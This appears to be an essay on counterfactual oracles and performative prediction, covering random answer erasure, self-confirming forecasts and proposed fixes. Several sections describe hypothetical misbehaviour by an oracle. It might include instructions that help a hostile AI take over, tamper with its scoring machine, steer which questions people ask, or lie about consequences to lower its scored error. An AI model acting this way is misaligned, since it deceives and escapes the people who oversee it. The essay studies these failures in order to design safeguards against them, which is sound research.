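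A more capable network would need fewer scores, because it could apply what it learned about one company to others. The designers can also ask many questions at once and let a single random draw decide whether to erase all the answers. This doesn't change the share of answers that receive a score, but it prevents a published answer from affecting the outcome used to score an erased one. For example, if the system published its forecast for a carmaker but erased its forecast for the carmaker's tyre supplier, the published forecast could still affect the supplier's profit.

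Training the oracle on historical data first would save the most time, but the oracle can't learn from that data which counterfactual its designers mean.

### Asking again

A user whose question goes unanswered will want to ask it again. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this because the first oracle may predict the second question. In the company example, suppose users ask a second oracle after the first one's answer is erased, and the second oracle forecasts 6. Users will probably see that forecast, which raises the profit to 7.8. The first oracle earns reward only when its answer is erased, so its best answer is now about 7.8 instead of 6.

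If users keep asking identical oracles until they get an answer, every erased answer is eventually followed by a published forecast. Each oracle then does best by predicting the profit that its copies' forecast will produce, and the only forecast that matches the resulting profit is 10.5. Repeated questions therefore bring back the self-confirming forecast that erasure was meant to prevent. Rubi and Johannes think this is likely in practice, because operators will want all their questions answered and so will repeat them, perhaps in different words.

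The simplest remedy is a rule against asking any oracle about the subject until the outcome is settled. Since erasures are rare, users could insure against the loss. The designers could instead have the oracle assume that all its later answers will go unread too, but it would then describe a world in which users are frustrated by repeatedly getting no answer. It would also almost never receive a score, because with p at 1 percent, five answers in a row go unread only once in 10 billion cases.

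### Several oracles

The same problem arises when different organisations each run an oracle. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own forecast but that people will read the other one. If investors in the company example rely on whichever forecast they can see, each oracle's best answer is 4.2 plus 0.6 times the other's forecast. Both conditions hold only when both oracles forecast 10.5, which is the self-confirming forecast, even though neither oracle tries to manipulate anyone.

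The organisations could avoid this by using one shared random draw to decide whether to erase all their forecasts. These competitors would have to cooperate and agree on what counts as an oracle, since banks and newspapers also publish forecasts. Rubi and Johannes consider having each oracle predict a world in which oracles can't exist. This would remove the interaction, but nobody knows how to train for it, because no random draw can produce such a world. The answers would also be useless for some questions, such as how to regulate AI.

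One proposal is to replace an erased forecast with one from a simpler system instead of leaving a gap. If the simpler system always forecasts 6 for the company, people see that forecast after an erasure and the profit is 7.8. The oracle therefore answers 7.8, and when this is published, the profit is 8.88. The error is 1.08, compared with 1.8 without the replacement. People also have less reason to look for another oracle, because they always receive a forecast. The oracle has to be unable to influence the simpler system.

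### Messages from other AI systems

An erasure hides the oracle's answer from people, but other events between the question and the score can still affect its reward. The forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* lists the possibility that a hostile AI system gains control of the reward during that time. The oracle might then give answers that serve the hostile system.

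Suppose that a hostile AI will take over on day 30 if people never see the oracle's answer. On day 25, someone asks the oracle for a forecast about day 31. If the answer is erased, the hostile AI will later be able to make the forecast come true or set the oracle's reward to its maximum. It could adopt a policy of doing so only if the answer contains instructions that would lead readers to build the hostile AI at once. The oracle then does best by including the instructions. Erasures are rare, so people will usually read the instructions, and the takeover may come on day 26.

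A chain of oracles could pass the message further back in time. If an oracle were asked on day 20 about day 27, a takeover would now fall within its forecasting period, so it would have the same reason to include instructions.

This scenario requires a hostile AI that would have arisen soon anyway, and an oracle that can work out what that AI would reward. The hostile AI must also be willing to spend effort in a world where the erasure happened for the sake of a world where it didn't. Only some theories of rational choice recommend this. Two oracles with separate erasures might not need a hostile AI to arise independently, because each could write instructions for building such an AI that would reward them both. But this requires them to cooperate without communicating, which an oracle that considers only the causal effects of its own answer would not do.

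Designers can break the chain by leaving gaps between forecasting periods, so that no oracle's period overlaps with another's. Short periods also help, because a hostile AI would have less time to take over. Designers can also limit how much an answer can contain, since a yes or a no leaves little room for instructions. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a separate design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a list of answers that its designers consider safe. However, two oracles that each supply five bits of a ten-bit answer could combine harmless halves into a dangerous message, unless the designers can check and score one half before asking for the other.

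### Tampering with the score

The proof that the oracle answers honestly assumes the oracle can't interfere with the automated system. In the comments on the same forum post, Alex Turner objected that this system is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle. Making the machine very hard to hack would still leave the designers running an AI that looks for ways to hack it.

The reply was that the machine can be very simple. It stores the answer, receives the true value from an independent source, and computes the distance between the two. Such a machine is much harder to fool than a person who reads the answer. The post's author later concluded that this doesn't fully meet the objection. A trained oracle might try to minimise the error the machine computes, and would then gain by tampering with the machine. Or it might try to minimise the real difference between its answer and the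 true value, and would then gain by breaking out and changing the true value. If no tampering happens during training, both kinds of oracle behave exactly like one that simply answers well.

The designers would presumably want an oracle that plans in an edited model, acting as though it had no influence over the true value of F even if it could escape and gain some. Erasing the oracle's answer makes the edited model unnecessary only if an erased answer really has no effect on F.

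### What a trained oracle has learned

Random erasure gives designers some assurance about how a trained oracle will behave. In Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, a learning system makes a decision, and a random draw then determines whether that decision becomes training data. If the system can't predict the draw, its behaviour in use can't differ noticeably from its behaviour in training, so an oracle can't give manipulative answers only when people will read them.

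But the oracle can still do harm before training corrects it. With p at 1 percent, a dangerous answer has a 99 percent chance of being read the first time it appears. Christiano's argument shows that an oracle that behaves well on the scored questions will also behave well on the others, but it can't rule out failures too rare to have come up among the scored questions.

Historical data gives even less assurance. Rubi and Johannes point out that an oracle's own forecasts never affected the outcomes in such data. An oracle that predicts what will happen, including the effect of its forecast, therefore fits the data just as well as one that predicts what would happen without that effect. In the company example, both learn that the profit is 6. Once people start reading the forecasts, the oracle that accounts for its influence answers 10.5 and the other still answers 6. Random erasure can distinguish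 them, because when nobody reads a forecast of 10.5, the profit is 6 and the squared error is 20.25.

Erasure is less effective at revealing an oracle that also optimizes for its performance on later questions. An oracle that maximized total accuracy could steer people towards asking many easy questions, and one that minimized total error could steer them towards asking none. Either would lose some reward by distorting a scored answer, but it could answer accurately until the gain from steering people outweighed that loss. Rubi and Johannes think training may well produce an oracle that considers each question separately, but they know of no way to guarantee this or test for it.

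How likely this is depends partly on the training algorithm. A commenter on the 2019 forum post described an algorithm that keeps a network unchanged after each success and randomises it after each failure. Each update depends only on the present question, but a network that goes long unchanged must give answers that also lead to success on later questions. Another commenter replied that most commonly used algorithms are known to optimise each episode's reward separately, at least roughly. A third thought that ordinary training might still produce networks that plan across questions if such networks are simpler or easier to find.

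### A version for sequence predictors

Christiano asked whether the design needs a reward function, and Armstrong (2019) answers in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that it doesn't. His oracle sees a series of observations and predicts the next one, much as a language model predicts the next piece of text. Whenever the system erases a prediction, it adds a special marker to the record. The oracle always predicts what would follow if the marker came next, even though the marker is usually absent.

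For the company that earns 6, the predictor forecasts 6 when the record has the marker. Without the marker, it would output 10.5, a forecast that remains accurate after publication. Armstrong suggests using the difference between the two predictions, here 4.5, to measure how much a forecast could manipulate its outcome. A good comparison requires a predictor that has also learned from published forecasts, which the original design avoids.

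He also applies the idea to agents that act. Such an agent would choose its action as if a default action had determined the protected variable. The formula is nearly the same as the one in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, so the lottery objection applies here too.

### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

Much recent theory, known as performative prediction, tries to find forecasts that remain accurate after people read them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) aims to find algorithms whose models work well on the data that the models themselves bring about. A counterfactual oracle, by contrast, is accurate only when its forecast has no effect. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that its answers therefore describe the wrong world, since anyone who asks a question expects to read the answer. The objection is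 fair for the profit forecast of 6 but weaker for warnings, where people want to know what will happen if they do nothing.

A correct published forecast may not exist. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) defines a forecast as correct if it equals the distribution of outcomes under do(forecast), the intervention of publishing it. In the paper's example, a government orders social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above one half. Many infections are certain without distancing and impossible with it. A forecast above one half therefore makes the true probability zero, and any other forecast makes it one, so no forecast is correct.

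They recommend making a separate forecast for each possible government response, for example few infections with distancing and many without it. These forecasts stay correct whatever the government does, as long as the forecasts affect infections only through its decision and nothing else influences both the decision and the infections.

Ordinary scoring rules can still reward lying in such forecasts. Suppose the chance of an outbreak is 30 percent with distancing and 95 percent without it. An honest forecast leads the government to order distancing, so the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the forecaster claims that distancing makes an outbreak certain, the government does nothing. The expected error falls to 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, and nobody discovers the lie because nobody tries distancing. Boeken and colleagues prove that, in general, ordinary proper scoring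 rules can't ensure correct forecasts in such cases. One of their remedies ties the forecaster's score to how well things turn out for the decision-maker. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) relies instead on competition between forecasters, as does Hudson's remedy for predictors that steer an agent. Its experiments used only a toy environment, and its theory assumes that all the forecasters have the same information.

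*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that doesn't need erasures. Developers train a predictor on a fixed dataset and never adjust or select it based on what happens after people read its forecasts. Observed consequences can enter the data only for a new training run. The predictor treats publishing a forecast as an intervention. For the company, it would predict a profit of 7.8 under do(publish 6) and 10.5 under do(publish 10.5). A separate program, whose rules people can inspect, decides which forecast to publish. If several forecasts would come true if published, it chooses among them. If none would, it can choose the one that comes closest.

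This avoids waiting for rare scores, but the predictor must infer the effects of its forecasts from general knowledge of the world. Bengio and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and nothing in the training rewards them. The argument depends on the assumption that training does not accidentally favour such errors.

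Heitzig wants to remove the choice between self-confirming forecasts, since a capable system might learn to influence which one is chosen. His oracle reports a set of values instead of a single one. Whichever part of the set people adopt as their forecast, the outcome stays within the set. The oracle must report the smallest set that meets his full definition of consistency. The smallest interval runs from the outcome without any forecast to the self-confirming forecast that repeated asking would reach, provided that a higher forecast never lowers the outcome and that announcing a range never provokes a reaction outside the reactions to the single values in it.

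For the company, that interval is 6 to 10.5. If investors settle on any figure in this range, the profit falls between 7.8 and 10.5, so they can't prove the oracle wrong. But to calculate the interval, the oracle has to know how people would react to forecasts it never publishes. An erasure event reveals only one of the outcomes it needs, the one where people see no forecast.
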